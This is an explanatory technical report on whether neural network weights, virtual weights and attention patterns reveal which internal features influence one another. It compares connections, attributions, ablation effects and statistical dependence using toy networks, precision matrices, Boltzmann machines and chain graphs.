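# Do network weights or attention patterns show which internal features influence one another?

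## What does it mean for one internal feature to influence another?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps until the function gives good outputs on a large set of examples. Most parameters are weights. A weight multiplies the output of one unit of the network on its way into another, so a drawing with a line for every weight would look like a wiring diagram. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run, often read the weights as one. They take a large weight from one unit to another to mean that the first influences the second, and a weight of zero to mean that it does not. In language models, the networks that predict the next piece of a text, researchers read attention patterns the same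 way. These are numbers that the network computes afresh for each text, and they determine how much each position in the text receives from the positions before it.

In this report, a feature $s$ influences a feature $t$ if setting $s$ to a different value by hand, then letting the rest of the network run from there, changes $t$. A weight only partly determines this effect, which also depends on the current values of everything else that feeds into $t$.

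### Layers, the residual stream and attention

The simplest networks are stacks of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, the vector $x$, and computes

$$y = f(Wx + c)$$

Here $W$ is the weight matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies input $j$ in the sum for output $i$. The bias $c$ is a vector of constants, and $f$ is a nonlinearity applied to each number separately, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each output is a neuron, its value is the neuron's activation, and the input to $f$ is the preactivation.

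Modern language models are transformers, which have a more elaborate layout. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a communication channel, the residual stream. At each token position there is one vector; every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

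$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + \text{attn}^{(i)} + \text{mlp}^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding and the other two terms are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in block $i$. At the end, one more matrix turns the last vector into logits, a score for every possible next token.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of the ordinary kind, which works on each token position by itself. Leaving out biases, its output is

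$$\text{mlp}(r) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, r)$$

and the entries of $f(W_{\text{in}}\, r)$ are the MLP neurons.

Information crosses from one token position to another only in the attention layers. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by three matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determines how much of the value at $j$ goes to $i$:

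$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, so each row of $A$, the attention pattern, consists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. (Real models also scale the scores by a constant.) Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the formula splits into the QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, which determines what it copies from there. They also described running the model once, storing the attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns fixed, which makes each head a linear operation in the second run. Much later work depends on this trick.

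### Features, and why neurons are doubtful candidates

The parts described so far are the ones an engineer would list, but the parts that matter to an explanation are features, which have no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and adopts none. Its working assumption is that a network represents a property of its input, such as a noun being plural, as a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, the activation vector contains $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their directions.

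A neuron is a direction that runs along one axis. The axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, since applying the same rotation to every matrix that touches the stream would leave the outputs unchanged. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each axis separately, so neurons are natural candidates for features there.

Individual neurons are often poor candidates for features because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a count for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which short explanations written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of roughly 307,000 neurons. The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks trained to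 compress 20 artificial features into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. When every feature was active on every input, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more than five, in directions that overlapped. Overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in others, but this does little harm if the features seldom occur together.

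Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this. An SAE takes an activation vector $r$ and computes a much longer list of feature activations,

$$z = g\left(W_{\text{enc}}(r - c_{\text{pre}}) + c_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

with a nonlinearity $g$ such as ReLU. It then rebuilds $r$ as a sum of learned directions, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. The lists can get very long. The background section of *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) recalls that one team split a 512-neuron layer into over 4,000 features and that another later extracted about 34 million from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

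An SAE describes a state of the network and leaves out the computation that leads from one state to the next. That is the job of a transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed as a replacement for a whole MLP layer. Its formula looks almost the same:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + c_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + c_{\text{dec}}$$

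but the target in training is the MLP's output, given the MLP's input $x$. Each feature has an encoder vector $e$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which measures how strongly the feature is present in the input, and a decoder vector $d$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the transcoder adds to its output in proportion. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs as well as their own.

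The case against using neurons as features weakened in 2026. Arora and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output vector, which has no natural axes and gives circuits about a hundred times larger. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features were near copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies made up around half of all feature activity. The study still found neurons polysemantic over their full range, with only their strongest activations as easy to interpret as a transcoder's features. Probing experiments in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons were less polysemantic in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through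 only a few of many small MLPs. Researchers use both neurons and learned directions as features, so the question of influence arises for both.

With learned features there is no weight in the model's files that runs from one to another. One has to compute it. Because everything in the residual stream adds up, whatever an early layer writes there is still available to a late one, and multiplying the output matrix of the one by the input matrix of the other gives what Elhage and colleagues called virtual weights. For two transcoder features in different layers, $s$ and a later $t$, the virtual weight is a single number,

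$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

the overlap between what $s$ adds to the stream and what $t$ responds to. A feature can also reach a feature at another token position, through a head's OV circuit. The attention pattern then scales the connection, and it varies from text to text.

### Four relations

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier and distinguish three kinds of connectivity. Structural (or anatomical) connectivity is the presence of physical links between neurons. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neural systems, and effective connectivity as the influence that one exerts over the other. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* (Stephan, Tittgemeyer and colleagues, 2009) explains that anatomy constrains influence but doesn't determine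 it, because a synapse's effect depends on its recent history, and gating by other inputs can enable or disable it within milliseconds. A trained network's weights don't change with recent activity, but its nonlinearities and attention patterns do act as gates. Artificial networks also require a fourth relation, attribution.

A connection is a nonzero real or virtual weight from one feature to another, or a chain of such weights through other features. It is a property of the network and doesn't depend on the input.

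An attribution estimates how much a source contributed to a target on a given input. Ameisen and colleagues define it as

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

the activation of the source times the weight that leads from it to the target. To get $w$ they hold the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors between layers, at the values they had on that text. The attributions into a feature then add up exactly to its preactivation. Where no such linear path exists, researchers multiply the activation by a gradient instead. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, score each neuron by its activation times the derivative of the log-probability of the predicted token, ignoring the sign. A derivative describes a very small change, whereas removing a feature altogether is often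 a large one, and so the score is only a first-order estimate.

An effect under intervention is what happens when someone overwrites an activation and reruns the network. This is influence in the sense defined above, and it matches the interventionist account of causation in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, which need not involve a human being. Such interventions are hard to carry out cleanly in a brain but exact in an artificial network, though the experimenter still has to make two choices.

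Testing a feature's influence by changing it requires choosing what value to put in and how far the change may spread. Zero ablation replaces the feature's value with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the feature's average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) slightly favors the mean because zero has no special meaning for an activation. An appendix to *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that zeros typically push a network into states unlike those that occurred in training. How far the change spreads determines which effect is measured. Suppose that A feeds into B directly and also through C. Changing A gives its total effect on B, while changing only the value that passes along the link from A to B gives the direct effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates this difference with a diagram of the same arrangement.

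Finally, statistical dependence is a relation between activations recorded over many inputs without intervention. Two features are marginally dependent if knowing one helps predict the other. They are conditionally dependent given a third variable if knowing one still helps predict the other once the third is known.

### A network with four numbers

A very small example is enough to pull these relations apart. Let the input $x$ be 0 or 1, each half of the time, and let

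$$a = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad t = \text{ReLU}(2a - 2b)$$

If $x$ is 0, then $a$, $b$ and $t$ are all 0. If $x$ is 1, then $a$ and $b$ are both 1, but their contributions to $t$ cancel, so $t$ is again 0. The table gives each relation for four pairs, with attributions to the target's preactivation.

| Pair | Connection | Attribution at x = 1 | Setting the source to 0 at x = 1 | Dependence over inputs |
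|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → t | weight +2 | +2 | t stays 0 | none |
| b → t | weight −2 | −2 | t rises to 2 | none |
| a → b | none | 0 | b stays 1 | perfect correlation |
| x → t | two paths, +2 and −2 | 0 | t stays 0 | none |

The weights from $a$ and $b$ into $t$ are equally large, and so are the attributions. But ablating $b$ switches $t$ on, while ablating $a$ leaves $t$ at 0, because it lowers the preactivation from 0 to −2 and ReLU returns 0 for both. An attribution that uses the gradient of $t$ itself misses even the effect of $b$. The preactivation is at the corner of the ReLU, where the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Software usually sets the gradient there to 0, which makes both attributions 0.

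Zero ablation of $a$ leaves $t$ unchanged on every input, but $a$ can still influence $t$. Setting $a$ to 2 when $x$ is 1 gives $t = 2$. Mean ablation also has an effect, since replacing $a$ with its average of 0.5 when $x$ is 0 gives $t = 1$. An ablation that changes nothing therefore rules out an effect only for the replacement value used. However, every intervention that switches $t$ on makes $a$ larger than $b$, which never happens when the network runs undisturbed.

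Statistical dependence is again a poor guide to influence. Since $t$ never varies, it is independent of everything, and no amount of passive recording would show that $b$ suppresses it. Methods that infer causal graphs from data usually assume that such perfect cancellations don't occur (the faithfulness assumption). By contrast, $a$ and $b$ are perfectly correlated because both copy $x$, even though there is no connection between them. Once $x$ is known, $a$ doesn't help predict $b$.

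The effects of single ablations don't always predict the effect of a joint one. Ablating $a$ and $b$ together leaves $t$ at 0, although ablating $b$ alone raised it to 2. The opposite also happens in trained models, where a joint ablation can change the output even though single ablations barely do. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect, but removing all six changes the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

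### Why anyone would read the weights

Researchers can overwrite any activation to test its influence, but each experiment covers only one input or an average over a sample of inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example. Suppose an intervention on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames, located before an MLP, makes some feature after the MLP fire. This doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same on another text, or whether the Polish-surname feature is sometimes active while the later feature stays silent. Researchers can't check every case, because a language model can receive more texts than anyone could test.

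A global account of a network's computation, one that holds for every input, would have to come from something that stays the same across inputs, which in a trained network means the parameters. In Dunefsky and colleagues' attribution formula, one transcoder feature's contribution to a later one at the same token position is the source feature's activation, which depends on the text, multiplied by a virtual weight that is the same for every text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the goal as reading a network the way one reads a computer program, and call the weights its most natural global components. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, likewise take the field's aim to be explaining how networks use their parameters.

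Many researchers have settled for explaining a model's behavior on one text at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they and their colleagues at Anthropic adopted attribution graphs, which map the attributions on a single text, mainly to avoid interference weights. These are virtual weights that arise from overlap between features and do nothing useful.

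The weights of the small network above show whether $a$ switches $t$ on, but only when all four are read together. Both $a$ and $b$ receive $x$ through the same weight, so they are equal for every $x$, and $t$ is 0 for every input, not only for 0 and 1. Someone who read only the weight of +2 from $a$ to $t$ might conclude that $a$ switches $t$ on, but it never does while $b$ is in place.

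## In which models do weights directly encode dependence?

No single weight in the four-number network showed whether one unit affected another. In some statistical models, by contrast, each pair of variables has one parameter, which is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given all the others. If a neural network were such a model, its weights would directly show these statistical dependences. They still might not show which units influence one another, because different mechanisms can produce the same dependences.

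### Gaussian graphical models

The simplest case is a set of variables with a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. If their means are zero, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how each pair varies together, fixes everything else. Statisticians call its inverse, $\Theta = \Sigma^{-1}$, the precision matrix. It appears in the formula for the probability density:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \Theta_{ij}\, x_i x_j\Big)$$

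If $\Theta_{13} = 0$, no term in the exponent contains both $x_1$ and $x_3$. For fixed values of the other variables, the density then splits into one factor for $x_1$ and another for $x_3$, so the two are conditionally independent. The density splits this way only if $\Theta_{13} = 0$. *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021) gives this equivalence between a zero entry and conditional independence for jointly normal variables. A Gaussian graphical model draws the matrix as a graph, with a line between two variables wherever their entry is nonzero. *Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models with Discrete Optimization* (2023) credits the idea to Dempster in 1972.

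Take three variables in a chain:

$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1.25 & -0.5 \\ 0 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every variance is 4/3. Dividing the covariances by it gives correlations of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between variables 1 and 3. So variables 1 and 3 are correlated although their entry in $\Theta$ is zero. What the zero rules out is a partial correlation, the correlation that remains after subtracting from each variable its best linear prediction from all the others. *Network reconstruction with local partial correlation* (2018) gives the formula:

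$$\rho_{ij \mid \text{rest}} = -\frac{\Theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\,\Theta_{jj}}}$$

For neighbours this is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.45, and for variables 1 and 3 it is 0. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) uses a similar example and interprets such a zero to mean that the two variables are correlated only because both are related to the middle one.

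No parameter has a clearer interpretation than this, but the interpretation has limits that matter for neural networks. One is that "all the others" includes only the variables in the matrix. If nobody recorded variable 2, the precision matrix of the remaining pair would have rows (0.8, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.8), with −0.2 in place of the zero.

The equivalence also requires normally distributed variables. Let $z$ be symmetric around zero, and let $u$ and $v$ each equal $z^2$ plus separate noise. Then $u$ and $v$ are independent given $z$, but their partial correlation given $z$ is positive. This is because $z$ is uncorrelated with $z^2$, so adjusting linearly for $z$ removes none of the correlation between $u$ and $v$. Conversely, the precision matrix of $z$ and $z^2$ has a zero off-diagonal entry even though $z$ determines $z^2$. ReLU activations are far from normal because many units output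 exactly zero on most inputs.

Finally, the precision matrix is symmetric, so it can't show the direction of influence. At least three mechanisms produce the matrix above, and no amount of data from the undisturbed system could distinguish them. Variable 1 could come first, with variable 2 equal to half of it plus noise and variable 3 equal to half of variable 2 plus noise. The same chain could run backwards from variable 3. Or variable 2 could come first, with the other two each equal to half of it plus noise. (In all three cases, the starting variable has variance 4/3 and the noise has variance 1.) Setting variable 1 to 1 by hand raises the mean of variable 3 to 0.25 under the first mechanism but doesn't change it under the other two.

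The weights of a feed-forward network do have a direction, but they aren't entries of a precision matrix. Consider a linear network in which every unit adds its own independent noise of variance 1, and write $B_{ij}$ for the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$. The precision matrix is then $(I-B)^T(I-B)$, so for two different units

$$\Theta_{ij} = -B_{ij} - B_{ji} + \sum_k B_{ki} B_{kj}$$

The sum runs over every unit $k$ that both $i$ and $j$ feed into. Two units with no weight between them will therefore usually have a nonzero entry if they share a target, because knowing a sum and one of its terms gives information about the other. Two units with a weight between them can also have a zero entry. If unit 1 feeds unit 2 with weight 0.5, and both feed unit 3, with weights 1 and 0.5, the entry for units 1 and 2 is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. They are then independent given unit 3, even though intervening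 to raise unit 1 raises unit 2.

### Boltzmann machines

A Boltzmann machine looks more like a neural network. Its units switch on and off at random, and each pair has a symmetric coupling $J_{ij}$. The probability of a whole pattern $s$ of zeros and ones is

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

It follows that, given all the other units, unit $i$ is on with probability

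$$P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{rest}) = \sigma\Big(b_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This is the formula for a neuron with a sigmoid nonlinearity, with the coupling in place of the weight. If $J_{ij}$ is zero, unit $j$ drops out of the formula and the two units are independent given the rest. Otherwise, switching unit $j$ on multiplies the odds that unit $i$ is on by $e^{J_{ij}}$, whatever the states of the other units. The coupling therefore shows both whether two units are dependent given the rest and how strongly, and the variables don't have to be normally distributed.

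Both models are Markov random fields, also called undirected graphical models or Markov networks. Buntine (1995), in *Chain Graphs for Learning*, states the general theorem behind them. If every combination of values has positive probability, a distribution has the independences of an undirected graph exactly when it is a product of positive functions, one for each clique (a set of variables all connected to one another). Traditional Boltzmann machines are the special case in which the distribution is a product of functions of at most two variables each.

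Boltzmann machines usually have hidden units, though, and failing to record them creates dependence among the recorded units, just as dropping variable 2 did. Suppose two visible units have a coupling of zero with each other, and each has a coupling of 2 with a hidden unit whose bias is −2. If nobody records the hidden unit, switching one visible unit on multiplies the odds of the other being on by about 2.4.

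### Chain graphs

These models have only lines and a feed-forward network has only arrows, but a chain graph can have both. Its one restriction is that a path that follows at least one arrow, and never goes against one, can't return to where it started. Deleting the arrows leaves groups of variables joined by lines, called chain components or blocks. The blocks can be ordered, like the layers of a network, so that arrows run only from earlier blocks to later ones.

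In his lecture slides, Lauritzen (2013), in *Causal Inference from Graphical Models*, uses an example with five variables. There are arrows from A to C, from B to D, and from both C and D to E, and a line joins C and D. The blocks are {A}, {B}, {C, D} and {E}. The joint distribution is a product over blocks, each given its parents (the variables with arrows into it):

$$p(A)\; p(B)\; p(C, D \mid A, B)\; p(E \mid C, D)$$

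Inside the block {C, D}, the distribution factorises like a Markov random field:

$$p(C, D \mid A, B) = \frac{1}{Z(A,B)}\; \phi(A, C)\, \phi(B, D)\, \phi(C, D)$$

Each $\phi$, called a potential, is a positive function of two connected variables, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

To check whether two variables are independent, we first keep only those two, the variables whose values are given, and every variable from which a path leads to any of these without going against an arrow. We then join any two variables that have arrows into the same block, and turn all arrows into lines. The two variables are independent if every path between them in the resulting graph passes through a variable whose value is given. For A and B with nothing given, only A and B stay in the graph and no line joins them, so they are independent. For B and C given A and D, the graph has lines A–C, B–D,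 C–D and a new line A–B. Every path from B to C passes through A or D, so B and C are independent given A and D. If only A is given, the path B–D–C contains no given variable, so B and C may be dependent.

This is the Lauritzen–Wermuth–Frydenberg (LWF) reading of the drawing. *An Alternative Markov Property for Chain Graphs* (Andersson, Madigan and Perlman, 1996) proposes another, now known as AMP after the three surnames. The two readings differ in what a missing arrow implies. The example has no arrow from A to D, which means that A and D are independent given B and C under LWF, but given B alone under AMP.

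Andersson and colleagues illustrate their reading with a simple process, which in the letters used here is

$$C = \beta_C A + \varepsilon_C, \qquad D = \beta_D B + \varepsilon_D$$

with correlated noise terms. The line between C and D stands for the correlation. A plays no part in D, but it does help predict D if C is known, because A and C together reveal $\varepsilon_C$, which is correlated with $\varepsilon_D$. So the AMP independence holds and the LWF one fails.

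For normal distributions, the difference comes down to which matrix has the zeros. Write the mean of the pair (C, D), given A and B, as a matrix $\beta$ times (A, B), and let $\Lambda$ be the covariance that remains. The AMP reading puts the zeros in $\beta$, whereas the LWF reading puts them in $\Lambda^{-1}\beta$. To see how much this matters, take

$$\Lambda^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda^{-1}\beta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

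The zeros in the middle matrix are the missing arrows of an LWF graph. Although there is no arrow from A to D, raising A by 1 raises the mean of D by 2/3, through the line between C and D. Under AMP, the missing arrow would mean that A has no effect on D.

*Unifying Gaussian LWF and AMP Chain Graphs to Model Interference* (Peña, 2018) gives an example that needs both kinds of arrow. Vaccinating a mother can protect her child, because a less sick mother is less likely to infect the child. An LWF arrow from her vaccine to her illness represents this effect. A gene that made her illness milder but left her just as infectious would not protect the child, so it would need an AMP arrow.

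### What a line can mean causally

An arrow has a natural causal reading, but the meaning of a line is much less clear. Lauritzen and Richardson (2002), in *Chain graph models and their causal interpretations*, warn that many plausible readings are fallacious. Peña, citing their work, says that a line cannot in general be read as a pair of arrows in opposite directions.

Lauritzen and Richardson defend interpreting the variables in a block as the equilibrium of a dynamic process with feedback. According to *Unifying DAGs and UGs* (2017), their proof builds a Gibbs sampler, a procedure that repeatedly redraws each variable from its distribution given the current values of the others. The sampler goes through the blocks in order. In *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding*, Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2026) describe this as two nested processes, a directed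 one between blocks and one that settles inside each block. They also extend the scheme to random influences that blocks share.

Intervening in such a system means holding one variable fixed while the others keep updating. Lauritzen notes that in a purely undirected model this gives the same result as ordinary conditioning on that variable. In the three-variable chain, holding variable 1 at 1 would move the mean of variable 3 to 0.25, and holding variable 3 at 1 would do the same to variable 1. Under this mechanism, the precision matrix does predict the effects of interventions. This is a fourth mechanism that produces the same matrix, and interventions on it have different effects from those on each of the other three.

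This result also holds only under certain conditions. Green (2001), in *Contribution to discussion of paper by Lauritzen and Richardson*, examines a process in which the variables drift continuously at a rate $CX$ while noise perturbs them. If the noise is independent and equally strong for each variable, conditioning gives the effects of interventions only when $C$ is symmetric, meaning that the two variables in every pair affect each other equally. The precision matrix is then proportional to $C$, so a missing coupling gives a zero. With one-way couplings, a missing coupling can give a nonzero entry instead. For example, if variable 1 affects 2, variable 2 affects 3, there are no other couplings, and every coupling and decay rate equals 1, then variables 1 and 3 have a small partial correlation of about −0.04 at equilibrium, although neither directly affects the other. *Conditional Independence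 in Stationary Diffusions* (2024) characterises in general which independences follow from missing couplings in such processes.

Peña (2013), in *Every LWF and AMP Chain Graph Originates from a Set of Causal Models*, objects that a process may not reach equilibrium in any finite time, so the graph may describe its actual behaviour only approximately. The problem is more basic for a feed-forward network, which doesn't settle towards an equilibrium at all. The forward pass computes each unit once, and units in the same MLP layer don't affect one another, so lines between them would have no equilibrium process to describe.

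### Is a neural network a chain graph?

There are two ways to turn a feed-forward network into one of these models. One keeps its units deterministic, and the other replaces them with random ones.

Buntine took the first approach. His chain graphs may contain deterministic nodes, whose parents completely fix their values. One of his examples is a small network of five sigmoid units, two of which compute the means of two noisy outputs. The graph describes the network accurately but contains almost no information about dependence. Buntine shows that one can delete the deterministic nodes and draw an arrow from each remaining variable to every random variable it reached through them, which gives an equivalent probability model for the remaining variables. In his example, this leaves arrows straight from the inputs to the outputs, and he remarks that the step destroys all the information in the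 original graph. The hidden units help compute the outputs, but the probability model of inputs and outputs is the same without them.

Shen and Cremers (2020), in *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks*, call deterministic hidden nodes a degenerate case and take the second route. In their layered chain graph, every unit is a random variable, and each layer is one block given the layers that feed into it. The units of a layer are independent of one another given all their parents. In the simplest case, where units are 0 or 1 and each layer reads only the one before it, the model is

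$$P(X^l_i = 1 \mid X^{l-1}) = \sigma(e^l_i), \qquad e^l_i = b^l_i + \sum_j W^l_{ji}\, X^{l-1}_j$$

The bias and weights come directly from the network. Each weight acts as a pairwise potential, like a coupling in a Boltzmann machine. The weight $W^l_{ji}$ is the change in the child's log-odds when the parent switches on and the child's other parents stay fixed.

The random model and the network don't compute the same thing. To find the probability that a unit is on for a given input, one has to average over every possible state of its parents:

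$$q^l_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(e^l_i)\big]$$

With 1,000 binary parents there are $2^{1000}$ states. Proposition 1 in the paper replaces the average of the function with the function of the average:

$$q^l_i \approx \sigma\Big(b^l_i + \sum_j W^l_{ji}\, q^{l-1}_j\Big)$$

This is exactly the forward pass of a sigmoid network, where the activation $q$ is the probability that the random unit is on. The proof assumes that the function is approximately linear in the parents' values, because one can safely move the average inside only if the function is linear. Other random units give other nonlinearities. Units that take values −1 and 1 give tanh, units with several labels give softmax, and a normal variable with its negative values set to zero gives approximately ReLU if its spread depends on the preactivation in the right way.

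Shen and Cremers acknowledge that the linear approximation is coarse, and accurate only when weights are small or the function is already nearly linear. The error can be large even for a unit with one parent. Suppose the parent is on half of the time and the bias is zero. With a weight of 0.5, the true probability that the child is on is 0.561, and the forward pass gives 0.562. With a weight of 8, the true probability is 0.750, but the forward pass gives 0.982. In a deep network, each layer also takes the previous layer's approximation as its input. Shen and Cremers suggest that this error might help explain why small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool networks.

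In *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023) constructed a graphical model for which the forward pass is exact. They start with the sigmoid network read as an ordinary directed graphical model, in which the hidden units don't have the values that the forward pass computes. They give each unit a separate copy for every unit it feeds, along with copies of everything upstream. They then make $L$ copies of each of these and divide the weights by $L$. The copies switch on and off separately, so as $L$ grows, their average approaches the probability that any one of them is on. In the limit, the forward pass and the gradients used in training are both exact. But this holds for an infinite tree in which every hidden unit appears infinitely many times, not for the network's own wiring diagram.

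### What the layered graph implies for a trained network

A graphical model helps find structure to the extent that edges are missing, and the layered chain graph of a dense network is missing very few. Each unit in a dense layer receives a weight from every unit in the layer before, so two such layers of 1,000 units have a million arrows between them. Training rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so the arrows remain. A trained network therefore has the same graph as one with random weights, and the graph can't show anything the network learned.

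The graph does imply that units in the same layer are independent given all their parents, but this removes only lines within the layer, not arrows between layers. Without lines inside layers, the model is an ordinary directed one, and the choice between the LWF and AMP readings makes no difference. Shen and Cremers allow for lines inside a layer, but the forward pass can't then be used to compute that layer. In a chain of dense layers, the graph also implies that a layer is independent of the one two steps back, given the layer between them. In a transformer, the graph doesn't imply this, because the residual stream lets every later layer use the output of every earlier one.

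This independence also differs from the kind in a Boltzmann machine, where a zero coupling between two variables means they are independent given *all* other variables, including those downstream. Two units in a dense layer always share targets, and they are usually dependent once the values of those targets are known, as in the linear network above.

More fundamentally, the random units are hypothetical. In a real language model, each neuron's activation is a fixed function of the layer before. Given its parents, it can't vary, so it is trivially independent of everything else whatever the weights are. This also causes problems for independence tests on recorded activations. Across many inputs, two neurons in a layer can still be strongly correlated because of what they both receive, as $a$ and $b$ were in the network with four numbers.

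In the random model, a weight is the change in a child's log-odds per unit increase in the parent, with the other parents held fixed. But the real network's layer formula already shows that the weight has the same effect on the preactivation, and the chain graph doesn't make it easier to work out the effects on later layers.

Shen and Cremers used the graph to design a training method that draws some units at random and computes the rest as usual, and their experiments test this method. On small image classification tasks, it did about as well as dropout, a standard method that switches off random units during training. For instance, when a recurrent network read handwritten digits with their pixels in scrambled order, accuracy was 90.5% with neither method, 91.5% with theirs and 92.0% with dropout. This is evidence that the random model is useful for designing training methods, but the experiments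 didn't compare the graph's independences with the behaviour of units in a trained network.

Attention fits the scheme less well than an MLP does. The coupling between two variables in a pairwise model is the same whatever values the other variables take, but the softmax in an attention head makes the amount that one position passes to another depend on the keys at other positions too. Shen and Cremers cover architectures including convolutions, recurrent layers and residual blocks, but not attention.

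Learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, raise a further difficulty because they aren't the variables in the graph, and changing the variables can change the graph. In the three-variable chain, replacing variables 1 and 3 with their sum and their difference leaves one line instead of two, because the difference is independent of both the sum and variable 2. The underlying distribution is the same. An independence between neurons therefore doesn't carry over to directions that combine them, and the dependence between two learned features has to be worked out for those features.

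## What does a zero or a large weight prove in a deep network?

Zeros among the weights of a feed-forward network limit which units can influence one another, although the weights don't encode which units are statistically dependent. If no path of nonzero weights runs from a unit $s$ to a unit $t$, then overwriting $s$ can't change $t$, whatever the nonlinearity, the network's input or the replacement value. To see why, suppose that overwriting $s$ changes $t$. Since $t$ is a fixed function of its inputs, some input with a nonzero weight into $t$ must have changed too. The same is true of that input, and of the one before it, so the changes trace a path of nonzero weights back to $s$, the only unit set directly.

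Weights show that one feature has no influence on another only if every path between them is missing, and a single zero weight is rarely enough for that. In the network with four numbers, $x$ has no direct weight into $t$ but reaches it through $a$ and $b$. In a transformer, a virtual weight of zero between two features rules out only the direct path through the residual stream. The first feature could still affect the second through the MLPs and heads in between, including by changing where a head attends through its queries and keys.

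### Path products

Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, turn the search for paths into one matrix calculation. They multiply the absolute values of the weights along a path, which gives zero exactly when some weight on the path is zero. Adding up these path products over all paths from input $i$ to output $k$ gives the entry $C_{ki}$ of

$$C = |W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}|$$

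where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. If $C_{ki} = 0$, output $k$ doesn't depend on input $i$.

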